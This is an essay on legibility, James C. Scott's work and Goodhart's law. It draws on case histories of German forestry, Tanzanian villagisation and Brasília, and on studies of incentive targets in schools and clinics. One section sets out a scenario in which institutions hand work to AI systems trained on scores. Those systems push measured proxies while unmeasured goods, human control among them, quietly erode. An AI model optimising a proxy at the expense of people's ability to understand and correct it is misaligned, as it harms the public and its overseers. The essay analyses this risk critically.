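# Legibility, measurement and the loss of unmeasured values

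## What legibility means and what it leaves out

Legibility is the extent to which a population, a place or an activity fits standard categories that a distant authority can read and act on. The political scientist James C. Scott (1936–2024) brought the term into wide use with *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of why many large plans to improve human life failed. He argued that states govern through records, which always leave something out. Officials who remake society to match their records can unknowingly destroy what the records omit. Economists and other social scientists have described a related problem with numerical targets, in which a good measure of success tends to become a worse one when rewards depend on it. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have combined the two ideas, asking whether institutions that rely on AI will pursue measurable goals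 so effectively that unmeasured goods erode.

### How officials simplify

Early modern European rulers knew little about how many subjects they had, what land those subjects held, or what it yielded. Their ministers based taxes on rough guesses and sometimes provoked revolt. Later officials developed tools to gather this information. Scott calls the results state simplifications, meaning written, standardised facts about the parts of life that interest officials, in a form they can add up. Officials first agree on a unit or category, such as the hectare or a type of employment. They then measure or classify every field or worker in those terms, ignoring whatever makes each one unusual. From the totals, they can learn things nobody knew, such as which income groups in a city suffer most from tuberculosis.

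Surnames began largely as a way to make people legible to officials. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent family name, and English clerks sometimes invented second names to tell one John from another on a tax roll. In 1849 Governor Narciso Clavería of the Spanish Philippines decreed that Filipinos take surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Officials gave each town a few of its pages, so in some towns everyone's surname began with the same letter. The decree forbade priests and officials to accept any document that used another name. But clerks rarely recorded people's earlier names in the new registers, and officials then found it very hard to trace property and tax payments from before the reform.

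Standard weights and measures replaced many local ones. The *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Local units often had a practical logic that standard units lack. An Irish family who heard of a "farm of two cows" knew roughly whether the land would feed them, which they could not have learned from its acreage. Local units also let the powerful cheat. A lord who insisted on heaped instead of levelled bushels of grain could raise his rents by a quarter while collecting the customary number of bushels. Commoners, unlike the clergy and nobility, consistently asked for equal measures in the petitions that preceded the French Revolution.

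A land register and its map tie each numbered parcel to one owner, who owes the tax. Scott contrasts this with an imaginary village based on his reading and fieldwork in Southeast Asia. When a storm fells a family's tree there, the trunk belongs to the family, the branches to the immediate neighbours, and the leaves and twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off. A register with one owner per parcel cannot record this arrangement, and where a state enforces the register, it tends to displace the arrangement. Under the colonial land settlement in India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost customary rights to the land and its products. In Scott's best-known case, German foresters also went from describing to remaking, replanting forests to suit their timber tables.

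### Why a state needs legibility

Scott calls the tools of simplification "as vital to the maintenance of our welfare and freedom" as they are to a despot's plans. His plainest example comes from a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. People in several other nearby towns use the same name for different roads. These names work for residents, but if a driver bleeding after a crash tells the ambulance dispatcher "the Durham Road," the dispatcher may not know which one. The state avoids this confusion by calling the road between Durham and Guilford Route 77.

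Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale when they tax, vaccinate or help the poor. Officials cannot vaccinate everyone without a way to find them, and they cannot match taxes or aid to people's means without knowing those means. Scott notes that a society opaque to its government escapes income tax but also misses universal vaccination. Legibility can also reveal unknown dangers. The US disease-control agency in Atlanta first identified toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS through a network of sample hospitals.

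Whoever holds detailed records of a population can use them to help or harm it. In May 1941 the statistics office of Amsterdam, under Nazi occupation, produced a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The map drew on an unusually complete population registry and guided the round-up of the city's Jews. The occupiers eventually deported 65,000 of them. Scott observes that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed the city's Jews.

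### High modernism, metis and the four conditions

Record-keeping alone does not produce a catastrophe, so Scott's explanation adds the ideology of high modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above on scientific lines. He distinguishes it from science because high modernists borrowed the prestige of science without its scepticism. They also tended to think a city or farm was efficient if it looked regular and geometrical.

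Their plans lacked what Scott calls metis, after a Greek word for cunning: practical local knowledge that comes from experience and is hard to write down. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is a simple example. Another is the advice that, according to legend, a Native American gave to European settlers, to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This rule works in different places because oak leaves open later where the spring is colder, whereas a farmer must correct an almanac's planting date for latitude, altitude and distance from the sea. Factories also depend on such knowledge. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers went back to following the engineers' specified procedures, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality.

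Scott grants that local custom can be cruel. In his imaginary village, women who have married in but not yet borne children get no food during a severe famine and must return to their home villages. *James C. Scott on mêtis* (Ramkumar, 2026) raises a different difficulty from research on disasters, which is that problems can outpace a community's traditional know-how. So to show that the disappearance of a local practice caused harm, someone also has to show that the practice was still doing good.

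A full-scale disaster, in Scott's theory, requires four conditions at once:

- Administrative ordering of nature and society, which gives planners the capacity to act on a large scale.
- High-modernist belief, which gives them the desire to do so.
- An authoritarian state that is willing to use force to carry out the design.
- A civil society too weak to resist, usually after war, revolution, economic collapse or colonial rule.

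Scott writes that high modernism could spur reform when it wasn't imposed by coercion, in parliamentary countries where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens.

This complicates the step from states to AI, since the companies that develop AI have no police or army. Scott did think that large firms simplify as drastically as states, though for them "simplification must pay". Tania Li's *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes* (2005) goes further by questioning the picture of an all-seeing state and pointing to the social reformers, scientists and non-governmental agencies that also attempt to govern. *High Modernism made our world*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, treats enthusiasm for social media as another form of the faith that inspired state planning.

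Even companies with vast amounts of data classify people imperfectly. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 Pew survey about the advertising categories Facebook assigned to its users. Only 13 percent of users thought the categories described them very accurately and 46 percent somewhat accurately; 27 percent felt misrepresented, and Facebook had no categories for another 11 percent. These figures are good evidence that the categories were crude, but only weak evidence that they did serious damage. The disasters Scott describes involved force, so they don't show whether unmeasured values could be lost more slowly without it.

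### Proxies, Goodhart's law and held-out measures

Research on targets studies proxies, which are narrower than Scott's categories. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they care about, as schools pursue exam scores in place of learning. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives practical reasons why a proxy rarely matches the goal. Some information arrives too late. For example, a journal editor deciding whether to accept a paper cannot yet know whether its finding will replicate. Resources are also limited, so a test can have only so many questions and a paper only so many reviewers. Finally, a proxy becomes people's target once they compete on it.

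Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's study of auditing in British universities. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* traces the effect to changes in the behaviour of both the managers who use the measure and the people whose work they judge by it. *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Goodhart's insight from that of the American social scientist Donald Campbell, which seems to have come first. Campbell was concerned with people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was concerned with inference, since a pattern that held under one set of rules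 may not hold under another.

France taxed doors and windows until 1917. The number of openings was a good proxy for the size of a house, and an assessor could count them without going inside. Peasants responded by building and renovating their houses with as few openings as possible. The count became a worse guide to size, and according to Scott the health of the rural population suffered for more than a century.

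Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that a metric can help people improve a system until they rely on it so heavily that further optimization is ineffective or harmful. How soon this happens depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise its score.

One way to find out whether an institution has passed that point is to use a held-out measure, a number that nobody is rewarded for improving. The name echoes a practice in machine learning, where developers test a model on data held out of its training. A school authority that pays teachers according to one exam can give pupils a second test that does not affect anyone's pay. If scores rise on the exam but stay flat on the second test, pupils have probably learned the exam more than the subject. The check covers only goods that someone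 has found a way to measure, and it stops working once managers begin to reward improvement on the held-out measure.

### Three ways a target can fail

Suppose a hospital must treat every emergency patient within four hours. A clerk might alter the arrival times, which is falsification. Staff might leave patients in ambulances outside so that the clock starts late, which is gaming, because the record follows the rules but patients wait as long as before. Or the hospital might shorten waits by moving doctors from the wards to the emergency department. The recorded times are then accurate and the improvement is real, but patients on the wards, whose care no target covers, get worse treatment, which is an unmeasured loss.

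An auditor who checks the records can catch falsification, and a stricter rule about when the clock starts can stop the ambulance trick. But when a hospital keeps honest records and meets its target, someone has to look at the wards to find an unmeasured loss. The fear that legibility destroys what it leaves out is a fear of this kind of loss, so proof of cheating does little to support it.

Not every target causes such a loss. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) studied the four-hour target that the English National Health Service set for its emergency departments. They looked for gaming, defined broadly to include false records, and for "effort substitution", in which staff put less effort into whatever the target does not measure. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and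 2006 and no evidence of either problem. However, effort substitution is only one way a target can cause an unmeasured loss. When peasants bricked up openings in their houses to lower the count, the darker, airless rooms were a direct side effect, not the result of neglecting another task.

### The AI version of the worry

Applied to AI, the worry is that companies and governments will hand more of the running of institutions to AI systems, and will choose and train those systems by scores because scores are what they can check. The systems would become much better than human staff at improving whatever the scores measure, such as profit, reported satisfaction or recorded crime. Goods that no score measures would get no similar improvement, and some of them would make high scores harder to reach. One is human control, meaning people's effective ability to understand, change and reverse what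 their institutions and AI systems do, as distinct from their formal authority. These goods would erode while every indicator looked healthy, even if nobody falsified anything, and by the time people wanted to object they might lack the knowledge or the power to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published an influential scenario of this kind in 2019.

The worry combines four claims, and any of them could be true without the others. A town that loses something, notices the loss and restores it has made an ordinary policy mistake, because the full worry requires all four claims to be true.

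1. Uncounted goods decline when institutions pursue a proxy hard. Held-out measures and case histories can test this, and cases in which the uncounted goods hold steady count against it.
2. AI speeds the decline. The right comparison is between similar institutions with and without AI, since people were chasing numbers long before. If AI makes it cheap to measure or protect more of what people value, the effect could run the other way.
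3. The decline goes unseen. A loss that appears in no official indicator may still surface in complaints, journalism or elections, so the test is whether the people who could act on it find out in time.
4. The decline becomes hard to reverse. Here the evidence concerns whether people keep the skills, records and legal powers they would need to go back. Clavería's officials lost one of these when their clerks failed to write down the old names.

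## Case histories of forests, villages and cities

Scott begins *Seeing Like a State* with the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The rulers wanted a steady income from them, and officials came to think of the woodland as a stock of saleable timber and firewood. Writers on technology still use the story, and Programmable Mutter recommends an essay that draws on it to compare social media platforms to plantations. But there is much better evidence for the story's account of what villagers and wildlife lost than for its account of what later happened to the timber.

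### A forest rebuilt to match its tables

Foresters could not measure every tree, so they worked from samples. They defined five size classes and calculated the volume of a standard tree for each, treating the trunk as a cone. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, one of the early forest scientists, sent assistants side by side across a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size class. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree. Beckmann then subtracted the leftover nails from the number he had handed out to find how many trees of each class stood on the plot. Multiplying each count by the volume of its standard tree and adding the results gave the total wood. With some assumptions about growth, foresters could then work out how much to fell each year without depleting the forest.

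The foresters' tables omitted whatever the crown could not sell. Villagers fed leaves to their animals and thatched roofs with them, ate the fruit and nuts, burned the twigs, tanned leather with the bark and made medicines from the roots, but foresters counted none of this. They also ignored nearly every wild plant and animal except the large game that aristocrats hunted.

The foresters then changed the forest itself, felling mixed woodland and seeding or planting Norway spruce or Scots pine in its place, all of one age and in straight rows. A stand like this was easy to count because it was already laid out like a table. Crews could manage it with a few simple rules, and merchants could buy logs of uniform size. In his essay for Cato Unbound, Scott describes nearly a century of steady yields at low cost, during which German forestry became the model for the rest of the world.

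By his account, the trouble came with the second crop. The first had grown on soil that the old forest had built up. Foresters had since cleared away the underbrush, dead wood and litter that sheltered the insects, birds and mammals that new soil depended on. Trees of one species and one age were also more vulnerable to storms, pests and disease. Foresters responded with fertiliser and insecticide, put up nest boxes to replace hollow trees, and had schoolchildren look after ant colonies.

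Scott puts the damage at 20 to 30 percent of timber production over two or three generations of pure spruce. The figure comes from *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (Oregon State University, 1968), a survey by the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that the harm took about a century to show clearly. If Plochmann was right, the foresters who planted the first crop died long before anyone could have proved them wrong from the timber figures.

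### Did the timber really decline?

The first serious reports of decline date from the 1920s, when the forester Eilhard Wiedemann found second and third crops of spruce growing badly in Saxony. Julian Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* (1997), attributes much of the problem to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Scott could fairly answer that planting one species everywhere is the kind of simplification he had in mind. But planting trees on the wrong site is a different problem from trees wearing out their soil, and it is easier to correct.

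*Evidence of productivity changes*, a later review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, says more bluntly that later investigations "have not confirmed an extensive problem" in Germany. Evans, a plantation specialist, wrote both reviews, so they amount to one expert's judgement. But other people's measurements support his conclusion. In south-western Sweden, researchers compared two generations of spruce on the same hundred hectares and found that the second produced 40 percent more wood in its first 40 years.

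Scott also says that foresters adopted the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, once planted forests began to fail. Germans used it in the 1980s mainly for damage they blamed on air pollution. Pretzsch (2014) recalls that while the public feared a general collapse, scientists were reporting that trees in Central Europe were growing faster. Pretzsch (2018) describes the overall growth rate as higher than ever before, despite temporary setbacks from drought.

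Faster growth doesn't prove that the soil is healthy. Trees now get more carbon dioxide from the air and more nitrogen from polluted rain, and foresters plant better stock, so any of these could hide a loss of fertility. FAO adds another cause of faster growth, the end of litter raking, the customary practice of gathering fallen leaves and needles from the forest floor. Raking had harmed the forest by removing nutrients.

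Declines like the one Scott describes also occurred elsewhere. In South Australia in the 1960s, foresters found that second crops of radiata pine yielded about 30 percent less than the first. They traced the loss to weeds and to burning, which destroyed organic matter. Once they changed their methods and planted better trees, later crops outgrew the first. In southern China, yields of Chinese fir fell about 10 percent between the first and second crops and up to another 40 percent between the second and third. But Evans found no decline across 86 percent of the Usutu Forest in Swaziland, where a company grew a single species of pine over 62,000 hectares and felled it every 15 to 17 years. On most of the rest of the forest, the second crop was poorer than the first, but the third was no worse than the second. How growers treat the soil seems to matter more than whether they plant one species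 or several.

Scott's claim that uniform forests are fragile has held up better. *The future of the German spruce* (Timber-Online, 2025) reports that the volume of standing spruce in Germany fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, and that foresters expect both stocks and supply to halve from 2050. It attributes the decline to climate change. Stocks of pine, the other main plantation tree, rose over the same decade, so the decline is due less to planting trees in straight rows than to choosing spruce for a climate that then warmed. But a country that relies heavily on one species still loses more of its forest when that species fails.

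Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, point out that no central authority ran Germany's forests except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany, which complicates the picture of a single state remaking nature. They also describe a common pattern in Europe, in which forest cover fell to a low point as people cleared land, then grew again after modern forestry arrived. Foresters have long told this history in their own favour, and Hölzl and Oosthoek treat that version as a professional trope. The pattern still raises a question about Scott's comparison, because some of the new plantations must have replaced worn-out woodland rather than the rich old forest he describes.

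Villagers who lost grazing, fuel and food knew it at the time. Many went on gathering wood and ended up in court. The historian Peter Linebaugh, in *Karl Marx, the Theft of Wood, and Working Class Composition* (1976), cites figures for Prussia in 1836 in which about 150,000 of some 207,000 prosecutions were for taking wood and similar forest offences. Forestry was one cause of these cases, along with poverty and new property laws. Some experts also objected early. Mölder (2017) reports that August Niemann opposed turning broadleaf woods into conifer forests in 1815, because it would change the "whole natural character" of a region, and that Edmund von Berg argued for keeping broadleaf woods in 1834 and 1844.

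People saw the loss from the start, but they weren't the people who kept the tables. Only the exhaustion of the soil supposedly stayed hidden for a century. That is a special case, in which an uncounted good feeds the counted one, and it is doubtful that it happened in Germany.

### Tanzania's villages

In 1967 Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, began urging farmers to leave their scattered homesteads and form *ujamaa* villages, from a Swahili word for familyhood. They would farm partly in common, and the government could more easily provide schools, clinics and clean water. By the end of 1973 about two million people lived in such villages, roughly 15 percent of the mainland population. That November Nyerere announced that living in a village was now compulsory, and over the next three years officials, soldiers and party militia moved people in by force. Scott estimates that at least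 five million had to move. In some places officials burned the old houses so that nobody could go back.

Planners liked to put the villages along main roads, with the houses in rows. Local officials reported the number of people they had moved, villages they had founded, wells they had drilled and plots they had surveyed. The campaign succeeded by those measures. By 1977 the government counted about 13 million people in more than 7,000 villages.

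The reports left out the fit between a family and its land. A farmer who had worked the same ground for years knew which patch flooded and which stayed moist in a dry year, and lived close enough to chase off baboons and wild pigs. Much of that knowledge was useless ten kilometres away. Scott writes that about 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent cultivation, so their residents had to walk long distances to usable fields. In the south-east, families had to leave their cashew trees behind. The national cashew harvest fell from about 145,000 tonnes in 1973–74 to under 20,000 in the mid-1980s, though disease and low official prices also contributed.

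Farmers understood the problem before they moved, so the government had to force many of them. Afterwards they worked slowly on the communal plots, sold crops outside official channels and returned to their old fields when they could. The government learned of the problem through food shortages. Between 1973 and 1975, Tanzania had to import so much food that, as Nyerere remarked, the money would have bought a cow for every family in the country. A severe drought struck in the same years, and nobody has clearly separated its effects from those of the move.

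The villages also brought some of the benefits Nyerere had promised. Primary school enrolment, as a share of children of primary age, rose from about a third in 1970 to more than nine-tenths in 1980. It is much easier for a government to build one school for 300 families living together than for 300 spread over a district. A count of schools and pupils would have recorded this real gain but nothing about the fields.

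### Brasília and its missing street corners

Brazil built its new capital, Brasília, on an almost empty plateau in under four years and inaugurated it in April 1960. Lúcio Costa drew the plan and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main buildings. They put government, housing, banking and entertainment in separate zones and joined them with fast roads that had almost no intersections. Most residents were to live in *superquadras*, large blocks of nearly identical apartment buildings with their own schools and shops. Costa and Niemeyer planned for housing, traffic and green space, and the city provided generously for all three.

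The anthropologist James Holston lived in Brasília in the early 1980s, and his book *The Modernist City* (1989) describes what the plan left out. In older Brazilian cities, people strolled, gossiped, courted, argued about politics and ran into friends in the street. Brasília had roads and large open spaces, but few streets of that kind. The first residents soon complained that the city had no street corners, and they coined a word, *brasilite*, for the malaise of living there. No city department measured chance meetings, so the evidence is what people told Holston and what they did.

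Brasília's residents altered the city. Costa had intended the local shops to open towards the apartment blocks and take deliveries from the road. Shopkeepers put their entrances on the road side instead, which gave some districts an ordinary shopping street. Richer families built individual houses across the lake. The planners had made no lasting place for the tens of thousands of workers who built the capital. The workers settled on its edges anyway and organised to demand legal recognition, which the government granted to one settlement after another. By 1980 three-quarters of the population lived in settlements that the plan had not foreseen, while the planned city had less than half of its projected 557,000 residents.

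Holston could find a loss that no statistic recorded because he could ask people what they missed, but his method is less good at showing how much that loss mattered. Residents also told him they valued the city's jobs, comfortable housing and safety for children. Someone who moved there for a better salary may have missed the street corner and still thought the move worthwhile.

Juscelino Kubitschek, the president who ordered the building of Brasília, had won an election and had to deal with a congress and a free press. One of Scott's four conditions, an authoritarian state, was therefore missing, so the harm was much smaller than in Tanzania. Residents could complain, rebuild and move house, and nobody had to grow food on unsuitable soil.

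### Cases chosen for their failure

Scott's subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, shows that he chose failures. In *The aestheticising vice*, the economist Paul Seabright thinks the choice still misleads readers. He tells of vineyard owners who relied on textbook knowledge, made a celebrated wine and became millionaires. When he begins telling the story, he writes, nobody expects it to end well, because people dislike stories in which textbook knowledge succeeds, though they forget that dislike when their children fall ill or they board an aeroplane. He finds Scott "in storytelling mode" and unaware of this bias.

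This is a serious objection to any estimate of how often such schemes fail. The campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980 was also a grand plan by distant experts who depended on standard reporting, and Scott's book has no chapter on it. It is a weaker objection to his account of how schemes fail, since a doctor can learn how a disease kills by studying only people who died of it. Scott's claims are mostly about how schemes fail. In Cato Unbound he presents the forest as a "cautionary example" of the dangers of simplification, conceding that simplification need not end badly.

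### Hayek and the market

Friedrich Hayek, an economist of the Austrian school, argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the scattered knowledge people use in their daily affairs. Brad DeLong, reviewing Scott's book in 1999, found it odd that Scott reached Austrian conclusions without acknowledging that the Austrians had reached them first. He took this rediscovery partly as a compliment to the Austrians, reasoning that their arguments must be strong if others keep arriving at them.

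In a letter to Cato Unbound, the political theorist Jacob Levy explains how Scott's argument differs from Hayek's. Hayek's planner fails because he does not know enough, whereas Scott's planners reshape society until they know what they need for their purposes, and they often succeed. The German foresters, for example, knew how much wood they had. This difference matters for the worry about AI because better information would solve Hayek's problem but not Scott's. An official with perfect timber records can still plough up everything else in the forest.

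Scott disagrees with Hayek's remedy, the price system. The anthropologist Fernando Coronil, in *Smelling Like a Market* (2001), objected that Scott focused on the state and criticized markets too little. In the Cato Unbound debate, Henry Farrell, who writes Programmable Mutter, made a similar point against Hayek. He wrote that global markets rely on standard grades of wheat or oil, and that sorting goods into grades destroys the local knowledge Hayek prized. Timothy B. Lee, a technology writer, replied that everyone who trades has to leave something out, and that what matters is whether rival standards can compete. If supermarkets sell only rubbery tomatoes that travel well, another grower can make money by adopting a stricter standard and selling better tomatoes.

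Lee's own example from the film industry shows where this fails. Studios wanted to be paid for each copy of a film, so they required makers of DVD players to permit only a fixed list of operations. On many players, viewers could not skip the advertisements. US copyright law let the studios veto player designs, so a rival could not simply sell a better player.

Scott accepted that markets standardise and that the gains in wealth and freedom can be massive. He doubted that competition would correct the losses, because large firms work hard to escape competition through lobbying, collusion and the courts. He compared them to the pirates of the early Malay states, who seized a point on a river, charged tolls and drove out other pirates. He preferred language as a model. Speakers share a common standard, and grammarians try to control it, but anyone can introduce a new word and others can adopt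 or ignore it.

### Coercion or measurement?

The damage in Scott's cases may have come from force rather than measurement. Lee argues that coercion sets those cases apart, and he offers the internet as a standard that spread with almost no coercion. Every computer on it has a numerical address in a uniform format, which is as legible as any land register, but people joined voluntarily and could stay anonymous. Levy makes the same distinction for land, writing that a high market price puts pressure on a family to sell, but not in the way that the Union Army put pressure on American Indians.

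Tanzania's experience supports this view. The same government promoted the same kind of village before and after November 1973. Before then, joining was mostly voluntary, so a farmer who thought a site was bad could stay at home, and most did. Once officials could overrule him, bad sites filled up. The right to refuse had served as a held-out measure, because each refusal gave the government information that its own reports lacked.

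Scott replied that coercion is a matter of degree, and gave an example with very little open violence. When the Dutch reached Batavia, now Jakarta, they picked out a group whom they called Chinese. These people didn't use that name, and their customs shaded into those of their neighbours. The Dutch gave them a separate quarter, courts, schools and headmen. Scott writes that after about sixty years, the largely fictitious category had become an identity that people lived by. To bring this about, officials only had to make a person's courts and schools depend on the category, year after year.

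I would put more weight on refusal than on violence, if the cases are to guide anyone.

An employee whose work depends on a score, or a patient whose insurer uses one, may have no practical way to refuse it, even if no one uses force.

### What legible states deliver

Illegibility can also harm people. In the Cato Unbound debate, DeLong gives the example of the Roman emperor Justinian, who complained in 542 that great landowners were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. One of those landowners, Flavius Apion, also headed the emperor's administration. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died, wrote to Apion begging for mercy and calling himself a slave, though he was legally free. The emperor could not see into the countryside well enough to protect Anoup. DeLong answers "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the idea that local arrangements shield people from a blundering state.

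Farrell adds in Programmable Mutter that hardly anyone, peasants included, wants to go back to a society run on peasant knowledge. He admires Scott's criticism but finds no convincing general alternative in it.

Political scientists have tried to test the benefits across countries. Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), measure legibility by the errors in census ages. People who do not know their exact age tend to give a round number, so a census in a country with poor birth records finds too many people aged 30, 35 and 40. Lee and Zhang use the Myers index, which compares the share of people reporting each final digit with the 10 percent that accurate ages would produce:

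M = ½ × (|p₀ − 10| + |p₁ − 10| + … + |p₉ − 10|)

Here p₀ is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in 0, and so on for the other digits, adjusted for there being fewer people at older ages. If 20 percent of people report ages ending in 0, another 20 percent report ages ending in 5, and the other eight digits get 7.5 percent each, the index is 20. This means that at least a fifth of the population would have to change their answers to make all ten digits equally common. The index ranges from 0, when the digits are evenly spread, to 90, when every age ends in the same digit.

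Lee and Zhang find that states with more accurate records of people's ages tend to raise more tax and provide more public goods. The measure is clever because officials have little reason to fake it. But economic historians also use rounding in reported ages to measure how well people handle numbers, so a good score may reflect schooling as much as record-keeping, and richer countries have more of both.

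Two other studies measure the records themselves. Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya, in *State First, Then Democracy* (2017), find that countries with better land registers when they became democracies later provided better public services. Thomas Brambor and colleagues, in *The Lay of the Land* (2020), score 85 states from 1750 to 2015 on whether they had a regular census, statistical yearbooks, civil and population registers, and a statistics agency. Scores tended to rise when more people gained the vote, which fits poorly with the idea that legibility is mainly a tool of despots.

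All three studies compare countries on things that governments already count. None measures customary rights, local knowledge or street life, so a country could score well in every study while losing them. The studies are good evidence that legibility brings benefits, but they can't show whether it also causes losses that governments don't measure.

### From cases to frequencies

A case history can trace a loss from the choice of a unit of measurement, through the remaking of a place, to the people harmed. It can also show how long those in charge took to learn of the loss, which was a harvest or two in Tanzania and a full generation of trees in South Australia. To learn how often such losses occur, a researcher would need a list of schemes compiled before their outcomes were known, and some measure of the benefits each scheme left uncounted.

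Even foresters, whose job includes measuring, do not have such a list. FAO found only four major studies of timber yields over successive crops. Foresters rarely kept records from one crop to the next, and most of those who compared crops did so because they already suspected a problem. The older evidence is therefore biased towards failure, as is Scott's choice of cases. Schools and clinics are easier to study because there are thousands of them, many become subject to the same target on the same day, and the results are available within a few years.

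## Studies of schools, clinics and nursing homes

When a school or clinic can earn money or avoid punishment by raising one number, researchers can test whether staff diverted effort from other work by measuring work that doesn't count toward the reward or punishment. Studies have done this in Chicago, Kenya, India, England and American nursing homes. The unrewarded work usually continued as before or improved more slowly than expected, and in India it improved along with the rewarded work. Only the nursing home research found a general decline in unrewarded work.

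### Gains on one test that missed another

In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago's public schools attached penalties to low scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade who scored too low in reading or mathematics had to attend summer school, and those who failed again usually repeated the year. If fewer than 15 percent of a school's pupils reached national norms in reading, the district put the school on probation and could eventually dismiss its staff.

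*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared the results with Chicago's earlier trend and with scores in Midwestern cities that had no similar policy, such as Milwaukee and St. Louis. By 2000, Chicago's pupils were scoring about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading. A gain of 0.3 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

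The same pupils took a state exam that carried no penalties. Their scores on it had been rising before the policy and kept rising, but without the jump seen on the Iowa test. Once Jacob allowed for the earlier trend and compared Chicago with other poor urban districts in Illinois, he found no gain on the state exam and perhaps a slight loss.

In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob warns against concluding that the improvement was an illusion. The Iowa test has more arithmetic and the state exam more problem-solving, so a child who had learned to add fractions might gain little on the state exam. Pupils may also have stopped trying on the state exam because it no longer seemed to matter. It had mattered earlier because local newspapers printed the results every year. If teachers had been preparing pupils for it and then stopped, scores would have lagged even if the children knew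 just as much.

Comparing questions within the Iowa test avoids these problems, since the same children answered them all. The share of correct answers rose by about 7 percentage points on arithmetic and number concepts but by only 4.3 points on problem-solving. Teachers seem to have concentrated on easily taught skills that the test emphasised.

The best evidence that schools diverted effort comes from science and social studies, which did not count towards promotion or probation. Scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in reading, but by only 0.08 in science and 0.05 in social studies. Low-achieving pupils gained least in the two uncounted subjects. Jacob based these figures on successive year groups within Chicago, without comparing them with other cities, so they are less secure than his main results. They suggest that schools moved time towards mathematics and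 reading, but scores in the other two subjects did not fall.

A trial in western Kenya had a stronger design. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) covers 100 primary schools, 50 of which were chosen at random to compete for teacher prizes in 1998 and 1999. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary. Schools won them by having the highest or most improved average scores on the district's exams. The Dutch charity that ran the scheme also gave pupils its own exam, which did not count toward the prizes.

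In the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that decided the prizes. Their pupils scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the district exams and about the same as other pupils on the charity's exam. The estimates are imprecise, so the gap between the two exams could be due to chance. The charity's exam that year also had mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, whereas the district exams were almost entirely multiple choice.

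The evidence is clearer on how the schools raised their scores. To discourage teachers from pushing out weak pupils, the charity gave a score of 15 to any pupil who missed a multiple-choice exam. A pupil who guessed every answer would score about 25, so teachers could raise the average just by persuading more pupils to turn up. About two-thirds of the improvement came from this, which is closer to gaming than to diverted effort.

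Teachers also held more exam-preparation sessions, but they were absent as often as before, and the dropout rate did not change. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had assigned more homework because of the prizes, but pupils reported no more than those in the comparison schools. Once the prizes ended, the gain on the formula disappeared. The researchers detected little learning from the scheme and no harm to the rest of the children's schooling.

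### When unrewarded subjects improved too

A similar experiment in India had a much better result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2009) studied bonuses for teachers whose pupils improved in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.28 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.16 higher in language than pupils in randomly chosen comparison schools. Pupils in the bonus schools did better both on questions they could answer by rote and on questions that tested understanding.

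They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. Social Programs That Work, which reviews trials of social policies, reports gains of 0.19 standard deviations in science and 0.22 in social studies. Among children who spent five years in schools that paid bonuses to individual teachers, the gains were 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies.

Glewwe and colleagues suggest that the early results may reflect exam technique rather than more learning. Indian teachers, like the Kenyan ones, held more preparation sessions but didn't come to school more often. Some of the science and social studies questions were multiple choice, so pupils may have used the same exam technique on them. Studies of coaching for American college admission tests have found gains of 0.15 to 0.40 standard deviations. If coaching has similar effects in an Indian primary school,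 technique could explain much of the early gain in science but probably not all of the five-year gain.

### Care that fell behind

In April 2004 the UK began paying family doctors for meeting targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, and up to a quarter of a practice's income depended on these payments. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 kinds of rewarded care and 19 kinds of unrewarded care. Every practice joined at the same time, leaving no comparison group, so the researchers instead projected each trend forward from the three years before the practices learned of the targets.

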